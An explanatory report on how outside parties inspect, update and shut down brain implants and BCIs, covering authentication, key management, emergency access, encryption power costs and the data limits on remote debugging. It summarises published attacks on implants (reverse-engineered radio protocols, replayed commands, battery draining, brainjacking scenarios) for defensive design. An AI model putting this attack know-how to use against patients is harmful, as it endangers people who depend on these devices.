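# Outside Access, Software Updates and Remote Shutdown in Brain Implants and Augmentation Devices

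## Brain implants, augmentation devices and the people who can reach them

A brain implant is an electronic device that a surgeon places in the brain, on its surface or inside one of its blood vessels. It records the activity of nerve cells, stimulates them with electrical pulses, or does both. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands that control, for example, a cursor or a speech synthesizer. A neurostimulator sends pulses to nerves or brain tissue. The best-known neurostimulation treatment is deep brain stimulation (DBS), which uses electrodes placed far below the brain's surface. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved DBS for Parkinson's disease and essential tremor, as Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues note in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance* (2026). Augmentation devices are a broader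 class that also includes wearable machines such as powered exoskeletons, which are motorized frames that move or support the limbs.

All of these devices run software, and more and more of it is AI. Because software has faults, and electrodes and brains change over the years, someone must be able to inspect the device, correct it and, if things go badly, stop it long after surgery. This is usually someone other than the user. A *handler* is any outside party with technical power over the device, such as a clinician, manufacturer, employer or state body. The *maintenance channel* is the wireless or network path a handler uses to read, change or stop the device.

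### The path of a signal

Connexus is a BCI that the Texas company Paradromics is testing. Its first long-term user is a 68-year-old woman in Michigan whose motor neuron disease has made her speech hard to understand. News India Times' *She lost her voice* traces how the device carries signals out of her brain. When she tries to make a "p" sound, her mouth can't form it properly, but cells in her motor cortex, the strip of brain that drives movement, still fire in the pattern for that sound. More than 400 electrodes pick up the pattern, and a thin wire under the skin carries the signals down her head and neck to a transceiver (a combined radio transmitter and receiver) in her chest. Paradromics says the transceiver then sends them through the skin to a receiver outside the body.

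A computer connected to that receiver runs the decoder, the software model that translates recorded brain signals into movements, words or commands. To produce words, the decoder identifies phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, and combines them. Additional AI then forms sentences, which the computer displays or reads aloud. The last device in this chain can belong to the user. *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA allowed participants to connect personal laptops, tablets and phones through Paradromics' Convey system without a separate sign-off for each device.

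Stimulation follows the same route in reverse. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) divides it into steps. An application sets a general aim, such as treating one brain region. Software, which may use machine learning, works out which stimulators to activate, at what frequency and when. The next stage converts this firing pattern into voltages and other settings for the particular hardware, and the electrodes deliver the pulses. The system can then record how the brain responded and repeat the process.

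Other people can reach a brain implant in the clinic or over the internet. In the clinic, a doctor or nurse uses a programmer, which is a tablet or small computer that exchanges data with the implant over short-range radio. They can use it to read the implant's battery level and stored recordings and to change its settings. At home, a phone or receiver can send the implant's records to the manufacturer's server and deliver new settings or software to the implant. Older stimulators can often be reached only with a programmer.

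An internet connection makes it possible to repair the device at home, but it also greatly increases the number of people who might reach it. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) use a standard scheme for rating software flaws to sort the routes into four types: touching the hardware, using a paired phone or keyboard, working from another machine on the same local network, and connecting from anywhere in the world. They consider an implanted BCI fairly safe from anyone who would have to touch it but vulnerable to attack over networks.

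BCIs use AI at several points along the path, mainly in the decoder, which usually runs on an outside computer, where power is plentiful. Some also use general-purpose models and platforms from other companies. Synchron, a New York firm whose electrodes sit in a blood vessel, works with Nvidia's Holoscan computing platform and uses OpenAI's models to extend what users can do, according to 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), an overview from the Chinese business press. Neuralink has demonstrated its implant with the chatbot Grok. Much of what a user experiences as "the implant" therefore runs outside the body on other people's software, which those people can change without sending anything to the implant.

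### What the user loses when a device stops

When a BCI that only records shuts down, the brain keeps working as before, but the user loses the ability the device had restored. For someone who can neither speak nor move, that ability may have been the only way to call for help. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) lists the loss of functions that participants may depend on alongside surgical complications.

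Switching off a stimulator changes brain activity. Conventional DBS is open-loop, meaning it delivers the same pulses continuously, whatever the brain is doing. Foulkes and colleagues cite studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder and tremor in which symptoms rebounded after stimulation stopped, sometimes becoming worse than before treatment. Losing stimulation can therefore harm these patients, whether the cause is a flat battery or a malicious command. Unlike a recording device, a stimulator can also do damage while it is running, by sending the wrong pulses.

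In closed-loop stimulation, the device adjusts its own output based on the signals it records. Adaptive DBS, which the FDA has approved for Parkinson's disease, alters its pulses as brain activity changes. Responsive neurostimulation, a treatment for epilepsy, detects abnormal activity and sends pulses to cut a seizure short. If a device's sensing drifts while its stimulation still works, the patient may receive pulses at the wrong moments, or none during a seizure, and there may be no outward sign of a fault. With adaptive DBS, a clinician may be able to turn off only the automatic adjustment and keep stimulation at a fixed level.

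These categories can overlap. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose CorTec implant uses the same hardware to stimulate the brain to support recovery of movement and to let the patient control a computer. Unless the designers separated the two functions, one shutdown command would stop both.

People can take off a worn device, so most failures do little harm. The IpsiHand is a BCI for stroke rehabilitation that reads brain signals from outside the skull. Kandu's *Randomized Controlled Trial Demonstrated Positive Outcomes for FDA-Cleared Brain-Computer Interface IpsiHand® System* (2026) describes a trial in which patients were told to use it at home five times a week for 12 weeks. A software fault on any one day would have meant a missed practice session. A failure in a powered exoskeleton is more dangerous while the device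 is bearing the wearer's weight. The wearer can fall if the motors cut out halfway down a staircase, so the danger of a remote stop depends on exactly when it happens.

### Handlers and their three powers

A handler may be able to inspect, update or disable a device, and a device can allow one of these without the others. Inspecting, which clinicians call interrogation, means reading what the device has stored or is recording, such as battery level, faults, settings or brain signals. Updating means changing the settings, the decoder or the firmware, which is the built-in software that runs the device's hardware. Disabling means stopping some or all of the device's functions, either by sending a command or by withholding something it needs, such as a licence or access to a server.

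Weeks after Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had his surgery in 2024, several of the implant's electrode threads slipped out of his brain and he lost control of his cursor. The company restored his control with a software update that changed the algorithm that reads the signals, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026).

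Updating is also the widest of the powers. Whoever can replace the firmware can install a version that sends out recordings, or one that does nothing, and so can inspect and disable as well. The power to inspect is narrower, though the recordings are of somebody's brain and no later update can call back a copy. Who holds what varies by product; the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Handler | Inspecting | Updating | Disabling |
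| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | Reads battery, electrode condition and stored recordings, mostly in the clinic | Changes settings within limits that the manufacturer built in | Turns stimulation off |
| Manufacturer or trial sponsor | Collects logs and recordings through a phone or server | Issues firmware and decoders | Sends a stop command, if the design has one, or closes a server that the device needs |
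| Supplier of the phone, operating system or AI model | Sees what passes through its own product | Changes its own product, perhaps without warning the implant's maker | Ends a service or drops compatibility |
| Regulator or other state body | Demands records from the manufacturer | Approves or requires changes | Orders a halt, which the manufacturer or clinic carries out |
| Employer | Could see usage data from equipment it owns | Could set limits through the vendor | Could lock or take back the equipment |

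The employer's row is realistic for a warehouse exoskeleton but speculative for a brain implant. No row covers intruders, but anyone who steals a handler's credentials gains that handler's powers. Researchers call unauthorized control of another person's brain implant *brainjacking*.

### Four security terms and one patient

Suppose a woman with Parkinson's disease has a DBS implant, and her nurse wants to lower the stimulation a little using a tablet that contacts the implant by radio. Before changing anything, the implant must verify that the message comes from the clinic's tablet and not from a stranger's laptop in the waiting room. This is authentication, which means proving who is sending a command or where a piece of software came from. Authorization determines what an authenticated party may do. For example, the nurse might be allowed to vary the pulse strength between two limits but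 not to access the firmware. Encryption scrambles the messages so that the stranger's laptop can't read them, even though it can pick up the same radio waves.

A month later the manufacturer releases new firmware. The file reaches the implant through a server, the patient's home network and her phone, and someone may have tampered with any of them. A digital signature guards against this. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The implant holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The implant computes the fingerprint of the file it received and checks it against the signed one. If anyone has altered even one character, the check fails and the implant rejects the file.

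None of these measures can replace another. An encrypted message may still come from an impostor. A valid signature proves that the manufacturer issued a file, but the file may still contain a bug. Computer security usually aims to keep data secret, unaltered and available to authorized users, and López Bernal and colleagues add the user's physical and psychological safety. These aims can conflict in an implant. For example, an emergency doctor without the right key may need access that strict security rules would block.

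### The limits that the body sets

When an update ruins an office computer, a technician can open the case, but only a surgeon can remove an implant, and the removal, called explantation, has its own dangers. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces*, a review of electrode materials, describes how a device and the brain tissue around it grow together over time, so that pulling the electrodes out can tear tissue or cause bleeding; the industry has no agreed procedure for it. If a device's radio and basic software still work, a handler can restart it from outside, so Schroder and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that a disabled BCI, or one in need of a reset, requires surgery. Their claim may well hold for a device in which a failed update has wrecked the software that would receive the next one.

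Estimates of an implant's service life are often 10 to 15 years. Schroder and colleagues give a range of 10 to 30 years for the highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers and cochlear implants. An implant from 2026 may therefore have to work with phones and withstand attacks in 2040. Many older devices cannot receive patches, though US law now requires makers of new devices to plan for them.

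Brain implants have little power to spare. In many DBS systems, a surgeon has to replace the battery when it runs down, and every radio session drains it further. Heat also limits power use, because a warm implant can injure the tissue around it. A comparison of eight designs that Schroder and colleagues reproduce puts the safety limit at 15 milliwatts, perhaps a hundredth of what a phone in use consumes. Two of the designs exceed it, including an early Neuralink design with 3,072 recording channels. Only HALO, a research architecture whose designers made the comparison, encrypts its data. HALO stays under 15 milliwatts, so the limit does not rule out encryption, but every security feature uses power that recording channels and processing also need.

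### Human use in late 2026

DBS is established medicine, but implanted BCIs have only just reached the market, in China. Regulators there approved NEO, a coin-sized device from the Shanghai company Neuracle Technology, on March 13, 2026, after hospitals tested it on 32 patients. Surgeons implanted the first commercial unit in July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). NEO's electrodes rest on the protective outer layer of the brain, and the decoded signals drive a robotic glove on the patient's hand, which can be fixed without surgery if it breaks.

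Neuralink's system remains experimental. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the company announced on November 25, 2026 that the FDA had allowed it to start what it calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is the larger study that the FDA requires before it authorizes sale. This one is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Neuralink says it has had more than 30 participants to date. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has allowed the trial but has not approved the implant, and that the company has not said how large or long the study will be.

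Ten volunteers in the United States and Australia received the first version of Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube that surgeons guide to the brain through the jugular vein, and the longest use has passed five years, according to 虎嗅网. In November the company confirmed that it had paused enrolment for the second version, which connects by Bluetooth, because of a problem with the lead, the wire between the mesh and the implanted electronics. Synchron told reporters that it had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not ordered the pause, according to Infobae. The company is redesigning the lead, whereas Neuralink was able to compensate for Arbaugh's slipped threads in software.

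Precision Neuroscience (2026) reports the largest count, with more than 110 patient procedures at 18 institutions using its thin film of 1,024 electrodes. The film's FDA clearance covers implantation for up to 30 days, so the count provides little evidence about maintaining a device for years. Paradromics, by contrast, implanted its first long-term participant in June and will follow her for six years. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that she had used the system to talk with her grandchildren on a live phone call, and in October the FDA allowed the company to recruit from across the United States.

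Augmenting healthy people is still mostly a prospect. These companies are developing their implants for people with paralysis, speech loss or similar conditions, and Schroder and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody was using BCIs to augment normal brain function. Paradromics does speak of enhancing human capabilities as well as restoring them, and lists direct interaction with AI among its future applications. But because so few implanted BCIs are in daily use, most of the evidence on repairing, attacking or stopping an implant from outside comes from pacemakers, defibrillators and neurostimulators. This evidence applies to a BCI only as far as the hardware, and the harm from losing it, are similar.

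## How a device decides which outsiders to obey

A maintenance channel that lets a clinician change an implant's settings will do the same for anyone who can imitate the clinician. The implant receives only radio messages, so it has to distinguish genuine messages from forgeries by their content or how they arrive. For years, many manufacturers gave their implants no reliable way to do this. They kept the message format secret and counted on outsiders not working it out.

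In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Daniel Halperin and colleagues showed that outsiders could work out how to communicate with a commercial defibrillator, an implant that monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. They tested the device on a bench, not in a patient, with their radio equipment close to it. *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008) lists what such an outsider could do: obtain the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off the device's therapies, and induce fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that defibrillators are meant to stop.

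Halperin's team also built three defences that don't use the implant's battery. They run on a small separate circuit powered by the radio waves of whoever is trying to make contact, much as a contactless bank card is powered by its reader. The first makes a sound to alert the patient when somebody opens a session. The second requires the other party to prove that it holds a key. The third sends a key to the clinician's equipment as a faint sound, which a microphone can pick up only when held against the patient's body. All three were prototypes, and the audible warning helps only a patient who is awake and able to react.

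Manufacturers were meanwhile moving to radios with a range of several metres, so that a monitor in the patient's home could collect data. Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues (2011) tested two newer heart implants in *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* and found that the devices responded to unauthorized commands from more than 14 metres away, with no clear line of sight.

### From the heart to the brain

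In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators*, published ten years after the defibrillator study, Marin, Singelée and colleagues (2018) reported much the same weakness in a commercial stimulator with leads into the brain. Once they had worked out the secret message format, they could change any of the device's settings, and a forged command would have worked on other units too. A brain stimulator is closer to a BCI than a defibrillator is, but they tested only one product from before 2018, so we can't infer how well today's stimulators would resist such an attack.

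Some attacks work even if the device never grants the attacker access. Marin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker drained an implant's battery so that it would last a few weeks instead of several years. An implant uses energy even when it refuses a stranger, so Halperin's team made the stranger's own radio supply that energy.

*Brainjacking* (2016), a review by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues in an Oxford neurosurgery group, gave this kind of threat its name. It separates "blind" attacks, which require no knowledge of the patient, from "targeted" ones. A blind attacker might switch off stimulation, drain the battery, copy the patient's details or push the output past the limits the firmware normally enforces. A targeted attacker would use knowledge of the patient's illness and electrodes to worsen movement, cause pain, or disturb mood and self-control.

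The physiology behind targeted attacks is fairly well founded, because clinicians have accidentally caused many of the effects an attacker might seek. Poorly chosen electrode contacts have set off uncontrollable laughter, panic and compulsive gambling. Whether an attacker could cause such effects deliberately is more speculative. The most alarming scenario in the review, training a person's behaviour by stimulating the brain's reward system, would require controlling the implant continuously over a long period and having some way to watch the victim.

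Pycroft and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had ever attempted brainjacking. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* also calls an attack on a DBS system hypothetical. This is weak reassurance, because an attack could easily pass for a fault. Implants fail fairly often for ordinary reasons, and according to Pycroft and colleagues, hardly anyone runs diagnostics on one that has failed.

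The review mentions blackmail, personal malice and politics as possible motives for an attack. It also cites a 2008 case in which attackers put flashing images on a website for people with epilepsy, apparently for fun. US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly had his defibrillator's wireless link disabled while he was in office.

Schroder and colleagues wrote a threat model, a list of who might attack a device, by which route and to what end. They assume an average BCI patient and, mostly, a low-skilled opportunist who exploits whatever is open. The threats they list include intercepted data, unauthorized changes to settings, and invalid or malicious updates. This is a sensible starting point, because few patients are worth an intelligence service's time and basic precautions stop most basic attacks.

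The choice of attacker leaves gaps, however. According to a footnote, state-backed groups may develop threats that the model doesn't capture, and the paper says little about prominent patients beyond noting that they will face more targeted attacks. The paper also ranks a society-wide BCI hack among the worst cybersecurity threats imaginable, but an opportunist is unlikely to carry one out, so the model doesn't really cover the paper's most serious concern. It also has no obvious place for a former partner who knows the patient's phone passcode, since that person has a specific target and needs no technical skill.

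Schroder and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone can alter the images or other stimuli around a BCI user so that the decoder misreads the brain's response. Logins and other checks on who is sending commands don't prevent this, because the attacker never connects to the device.

The ethics boards that review trials of implanted BCIs may miss all of this. *Mind the gap*, a paper on the ethics of such research, points out that most of these boards have no cybersecurity expert.

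### One connection, step by step

Most of the safeguards described here appear in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, guidance for manufacturers that the FDA issued on February 3, 2026. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly, so that even a short-range magnetic link between an implant and a clinic's programmer counts.

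The nurse's tablet and the implant first have to be paired, which means acquiring the keys they will later use to identify each other. Headphones and a phone can pair with a button press or a number on a screen, but an implant has no buttons or screen. The manufacturer can load keys before surgery, but these work only for the first tablet, not for its replacement six years later. Otherwise, pairing has to depend on something that only a person physically close to the patient can do.

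Marin and colleagues proposed a stimulator that would make a random key from small fluctuations in the brain's electrical activity, which its electrodes can already record and nobody can measure from a distance. The stimulator would then send the key as a very weak electrical signal through its metal case and the patient's skin to a programmer touching the body. This takes about 1.5 seconds, and an eavesdropper a few centimetres away can't pick up the signal. Help Net Security's *Researchers propose scheme to secure brain implants* describes the key as 128 bits long and valid for only one session. Marin and colleagues estimated that each bit of the key contains about 0.91 bits of real unpredictability, so a 128-bit key would contain roughly 116 bits, which is still far too many to guess.

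Once the devices share a key, each must prove its identity whenever they connect. The implant sends the tablet a random number. The tablet combines this number with its key in a calculation that is easy to check but practically impossible to reverse, and sends back the result. A stranger who overhears the exchange cannot reuse the result, because the number will be different next time. The tablet then challenges the implant in the same way, because a nurse who receives forged readings could choose a harmful setting in good faith. The FDA mentions the link between a clinician's programmer and a neurostimulator as one where false data could hurt the patient.

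Each command also needs a fresh number, called a *nonce*. Otherwise someone could record today's genuine command to lower the stimulation and play it back next week without decrypting it. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because a copy of a valid encrypted message is also valid. Marin and colleagues found that the stimulator they tested accepted replayed commands. The FDA recommends protection against replay for critical communications, such as potentially harmful commands.

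After identifying the tablet, the implant must apply the rule for what that tablet may do. The FDA recommends giving each role, such as patient, caregiver or clinician, only the access it needs, and refusing everything the rules don't expressly permit. Someone who steals the patient's login should not be able to reach the clinician's controls or the manufacturer's maintenance functions. Schroder and colleagues suggest two kinds of login, one for reading data and another for making changes, with the second available only on trusted equipment. The patient could reset or block either.

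Even an authorized command may be wrong. The FDA therefore recommends checking that incoming values fall within safe limits, which would stop a nurse's typing error as well as some attacks. The device's firmware enforces this check, so a malicious update could remove it.

For actions that could cause harm if the electronic checks failed, the guidance adds a physical signal of intent. Somebody would have to do something out of the ordinary, such as press a switch, before the device accepted the session or command. The FDA reasons that every cryptographic scheme depends on keys remaining secret, and keys leak. In another of its examples, a programmer gains extra privileges by using a very short-range radio link that a monitor across the room can't imitate. Requiring a physical signal improves security by limiting what a handler can do from another city, but it also rules out some of the remote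 repairs that the internet connection was supposed to make possible.

The session should end automatically after a set time, in case the nurse forgets to log out and leaves the tablet on a desk. The system should also record who connected, what they changed and which attempts failed. The FDA wants copies of these logs stored outside the device, where investigators can examine them later. If hospitals had kept such records for the past twenty years, the absence of known brainjacking cases would be much stronger evidence that none had occurred.

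All of these steps fail if the keys are badly managed. The FDA warns against passwords that are the same on every device, and against designs in which breaking into one implant reveals the keys to others. It also advises against using serial numbers as keys, because patients may give out the number when they ask about a recall. The FDA calls secret message formats inherently weak, since anyone who works one out can pass for an authorized user.

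The equipment around the implant may also be the weak point. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor*, a notice about flaws in a home monitor for people with heart implants. The flaws included sensitive information stored without encryption and an empty password in a configuration file. CISA rated the overall severity at 7.0 out of 10 and warned that an attacker could access data and manipulate the monitor. Medtronic (2025) published its own bulletin the same month and reported in an update dated May 7, 2026, more than nine months later, that it had released the final security fixes. The CISA notice doesn't cover brain implants, but many of them also depend on a phone or receiver in the patient's home.

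### The patient who arrives without a key

Suppose a man with a DBS implant falls off a ladder while on holiday and arrives unconscious at the nearest hospital, where the doctors want an MRI scan. Many stimulators need their settings changed before a scan is safe. His own clinic is closed, and this hospital has never dealt with his implant. If the implant rejects everyone without the right key, these doctors won't be able to change its settings. Gollakota and colleagues warn that being unable to adjust or disable an implant in an emergency could be fatal.

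Access by touch, as Marin and colleagues propose, would work here. The doctors would need a compatible programmer but no prior arrangement with the patient. But touch proves only that someone is near the patient, not who they are. The scheme assumes that patients would notice a stranger touching them for a second or two. An unconscious patient would not, and someone who relies on carers is touched all day. The proposal also does not address an attacker taking over a smartwatch the patient is already wearing.

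The patient could carry the key on a card, a bracelet or a phone. This is cheap and doesn't depend on a network. But people lose things, particularly in accidents, and a thief who took the patient's wallet with the card in it would also have the key to the implant. A paralysed person would usually have to leave the key with someone else.

Hospitals could hold the keys instead. In the design that Halperin's team tested, every programmer contained a master key from which it could calculate the key to any implant. Any hospital with a programmer could then help any patient, but anyone who extracted the master key from one machine could unlock all of the implants. A central server can avoid this by releasing one patient's key at a time to doctors who identify themselves, and Pycroft and colleagues list server-based key management among the possible solutions. The server must then be reachable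 in an emergency. In 2020, a ransomware attack on a German hospital, cited in the FDA's guidance, forced patients to be taken elsewhere. During such an attack, ambulances bring patients to hospitals that have never treated them while the computers that might supply the keys are down. Giving more hospitals access makes a failure less likely, but it also increases the number of staff who could misuse a key or have one stolen.

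Gollakota and colleagues instead moved access control outside the body, to a radio called the *shield* that the patient would wear near the implant, for instance as a necklace. Authorized programmers communicate with the shield over an encrypted link, and the shield relays their messages to the implant. If anyone sends a command directly to the implant, the shield transmits radio noise so that the implant cannot read it. The shield also covers the implant's replies with noise so that no other device can read them.

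The shield must receive those replies through its own noise, which is difficult. The short path through the air to the shield's receiving antenna multiplies the noise signal *j* by some factor *A*. The shield also feeds a second signal directly into that antenna's circuit, which multiplies signals by a factor *B*. If the second signal is −(*A*/*B*) × *j*, the two add up to *A* × *j* − *A* × *j* = 0 at the antenna, leaving only the implant's reply. Anywhere else, the two signals travel along different paths and don't cancel.

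The team tested a prototype with a defibrillator and a second type of heart implant, with no patients present. An eavesdropper 20 centimetres away got nearly half the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing, while the shield lost only 0.2% of the data packets. Unauthorized commands failed even from 20 centimetres when the attacker's transmitter was as strong as the shield's. With a transmitter 100 times stronger, an attacker could still get through from less than 5 metres with a clear line of sight, compared with up to 27 metres without the shield. The shield detected every one of these attempts and raised an alarm.

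The shield suits this problem well because doctors can take the necklace off in an emergency, leaving the implant as accessible as it was before. It can also protect people who already have implants. Denning and colleagues had earlier proposed a related device, the "cloaker", which would also make the implant accessible when the wearer removed it. But an attacker can remove a necklace too, and Pycroft and colleagues expect many patients to find it a nuisance and leave it at home. Deliberate jamming also raises legal questions that vary by country.

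The shield would be harder to adapt to a BCI that sends recordings over Bluetooth all day. It has to sit much closer to the implant than half a radio wavelength to defeat directional antennas. Half a wavelength was about 37 centimetres for the heart implants in the study, but it is about 6 centimetres at Bluetooth's higher frequency, so the shield would have to be on the user's head or chest, right next to the transmitter. Its noise could also disrupt nearby phones and headphones.

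The last option is an emergency override built into the implant. Pycroft and colleagues think that implants must have one, but acknowledge that attackers could exploit it. Designers can reduce the danger by limiting what the override can do, for example to turning stimulation off or restoring the last settings that the patient's own clinic approved. Turning stimulation off can still cause harm because symptoms can rebound, and an override that does only this would still let an intruder carry out the simplest blind attack.

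An override that requires physical contact, allows only a few actions and leaves a record looks like the least bad option. An attacker would have to be at the patient's side, and anyone that close usually has easier ways to hurt the patient. No one has shown how well this would work in a busy emergency department with staff who have never handled the implant.

A BCI that only records can have stricter access controls, because emergency staff will rarely need to change its settings. The more likely emergency is that a user who speaks through the implant arrives at the hospital fully conscious but without the computer that runs the decoder. The hospital then needs a quick way to connect a replacement, or the patient can't tell anyone what is wrong.

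### What encryption costs in power

Designers who left encryption out of brain implants have often said the devices had too little power for it. The Center for Neurotechnology's *Engineering data security for brain-computer interfaces* (2017) stated that strict limits on size and power ruled out conventional cryptography. It described a transmitter that instead disguised the data by changing the physical properties of the radio signal.

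The HALO project has since reported how much power encryption needs in its chip design, which stays within the 15-milliwatt safety limit. Karageorgos, Sriram and colleagues explain in *HALO* that the limit is meant to keep an implant from warming brain tissue by more than 1 °C. The electrodes, amplifiers and other analog parts use some of the power, which leaves 12 milliwatts for processing and radio. HALO samples each of 96 channels 30,000 times a second at 16 bits per sample, which produces about 46 million bits per second. The circuit that encrypts this stream with AES, a widely used standard cipher, needs 0.11 milliwatts.

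Encryption needs less than 1% of the 12 milliwatts available. A circuit that HALO uses to predict seizures by comparing signals from different channels needs about 40 times as much. If the power needed for encryption rises in proportion to the amount of data, even the early Neuralink design with 3,072 channels, which had a problem with the power limit for other reasons, would need only about 1.3 milliwatts to encrypt everything it recorded.

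The figure comes from chip-design software, and the team's results for its later, manufactured chip don't include the encryption circuit. It also depends on a circuit built for encryption. Across its tasks, HALO used 4 to 57 times less power than software doing the same work on a general-purpose processor. A manufacturer therefore has to plan for encryption when it designs the chip, years before the first patient receives one.

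Combining encryption with compression can also save power, because the radio has less to send. *An Energy-efficient Compressed Sensing Based Encryption Scheme for Wireless Neural Recording* (2020) describes a prototype that did both in one step and cut the data to an eighth of its original size. Its chip and microcontroller together used 0.442 milliwatts during encrypted transmission. The reconstructed signals closely matched the originals, with a correlation of 0.973, while 200,000 attempts to recover them from the encrypted data alone, without the key, never achieved a correlation above 0.054. An attacker who also had some of the original recordings would be harder to resist, and a standard cipher such as AES has been studied far more against such attackers.

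Schroder and colleagues suggest saving power by encrypting only the data that leaves the implant, since no one can reach its memory without surgery. That reasoning holds while the device is in the body, but after a surgeon removes it or the patient dies, whoever has the implant also has any unencrypted recordings left on it.

Checking who sent a command involves far less data than encrypting a stream of recordings, so the calculations should use little power. Keeping a radio ready to receive commands and storing detailed logs use more, which matters especially for a stimulator with a non-rechargeable battery. Pycroft and colleagues put the life of such batteries at less than a year to a decade, and every extra function brings forward the surgery to replace them.

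None of this helps people whose implants lack the memory or circuits for cryptography. When Gollakota and colleagues wrote in 2011, surgeons in the United States were implanting about 300,000 wireless devices a year. Patients whose implants can't run cryptography may have to choose between wearing a protective device and having another operation.

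## Inspecting and debugging a device inside the body

An engineer with valid credentials may still learn little about what has gone wrong inside an implant. Suppose a paralysed man reports that his cursor has started pulling to the left. Several causes can look the same on the screen: a low battery, a broken wire, a setting changed by a carer, an overnight update to his phone, or a decoder that no longer fits his brain signals, which drift over time.

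The quickest checks need only a few numbers, such as battery voltage and impedance, which is the opposition that an electrode and the tissue around it offer to a small test current. A very high impedance suggests a broken wire, and a very low one suggests a short circuit. The pattern of failures also helps identify the cause. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026), or 16 per thread if they are evenly spread. If 16 neighbouring electrodes lose their signal at the same time, their thread has probably moved, as several did in the company's first participant, whereas scattered losses would suggest another cause.

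The engineer then needs the device's settings and software versions, including those of the phone app and the decoder. The FDA recommends that authorized users be able to obtain a device's software configuration in machine-readable form. Error records show when each fault occurred. If the phone updated itself just before the faults began, the update may be the cause.

When a cursor keeps pulling left, an engineer can look for the cause by comparing the decoder's input with its output. This is fairly easy because the decoder usually runs on an outside computer. If the input looks the same as it did when the cursor worked properly, the decoder or the software after it is probably at fault. If the input has changed, the cause lies in the brain, the electrodes or the implant's own processing. The engineer may need the raw brain signals to tell which, but most of those never leave the implant.

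### Why the raw signal stays inside

The data rate of a recording is the number of channels times the samples per second times the bits per sample. The survey by HALO's designers, which Schroder and colleagues reproduce, lists an early Neuralink design with 3,072 channels, 18,600 samples per second and 10 bits per sample, or about 571 megabits per second. For the current N1, Neuralink gives 1,024 electrodes, each sampled 20,000 times per second at 10 bits per sample, or 204.8 megabits per second. The company says the implant can send about 1 megabit per second by radio.

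Heat is the main reason for the gap. In *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) estimate that an implant of a few cubic centimetres can use about 70 milliwatts before it warms the tissue by 1 °C. (HALO's designers worked to a much stricter limit of 15 milliwatts.) Halving the 70 milliwatts for safety leaves 35, of which the radio typically gets about a third, or roughly 10. A low-energy Bluetooth radio like the N1's uses about 10 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per bit, so 10 milliwatts lets it send about a million bits per second.

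The last column below shows the radio power that each design would need to send everything it records at 10 nanojoules a bit.

| Design | Channels | Samples per second | Bits per sample | Raw data (megabits per second) | Radio power (milliwatts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medtronic stimulator in the HALO survey | 4 | 250 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| NeuroPace stimulator in the HALO survey | 8 | 250 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
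| Current Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | 20,000 | 10 | 204.8 | 2,048 |
| Early Neuralink design | 3,072 | 18,600 | 10 | 571.4 | 5,714 |

By this calculation, the two stimulators record little enough data to send all of it. The bottleneck affects BCIs with many channels, so decades of experience with stimulators won't help much in solving it.

Faster radios exist. Sen and colleagues list an implant called BISC that records from 1,024 sites at a time and sends 108 megabits per second over an ultra-wideband radio, which spreads very short pulses across a broad range of frequencies. Its transmitter uses 39 trillionths of a joule per bit. At that energy per bit, sending the N1's whole raw stream would take about 8 milliwatts. But a radio is hardware, so a software update can't give a faster one to someone who already has a Bluetooth implant.

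### What compression hides

Lossless compression can't shrink these recordings enough for the implant's radio to send them in full. Neuralink published an hour of raw recordings from a monkey playing a video game and asked outsiders to compress them more than 200-fold without loss. The method had to work within a millisecond and use less than 10 milliwatts, including the radio. Zip compression reduced the data by a factor of 2.2. According to Sen and colleagues, later analysis put the theoretical limit below a factor of 10, because the recordings contain random electrical noise, which has no pattern to compress. Even after a tenfold reduction, the N1 would have 20 times as much data as its radio can carry.

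Designers therefore discard data. A common method keeps only *spikes*, the voltage pulses of about a millisecond that nerve cells produce when they fire. The implant reports only the moments when the voltage crosses a threshold. In *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Energy-Efficient Neural Recording in Wireless Implantable BCIs*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also lowered the sampling rate separately for each electrode, so that the circuit never measured much of what it would have discarded. This cut dynamic power, which varies with the circuit's activity, by up to 52%. Their prototype was worn outside the head and tested on existing recordings, so the savings may differ in an implant.

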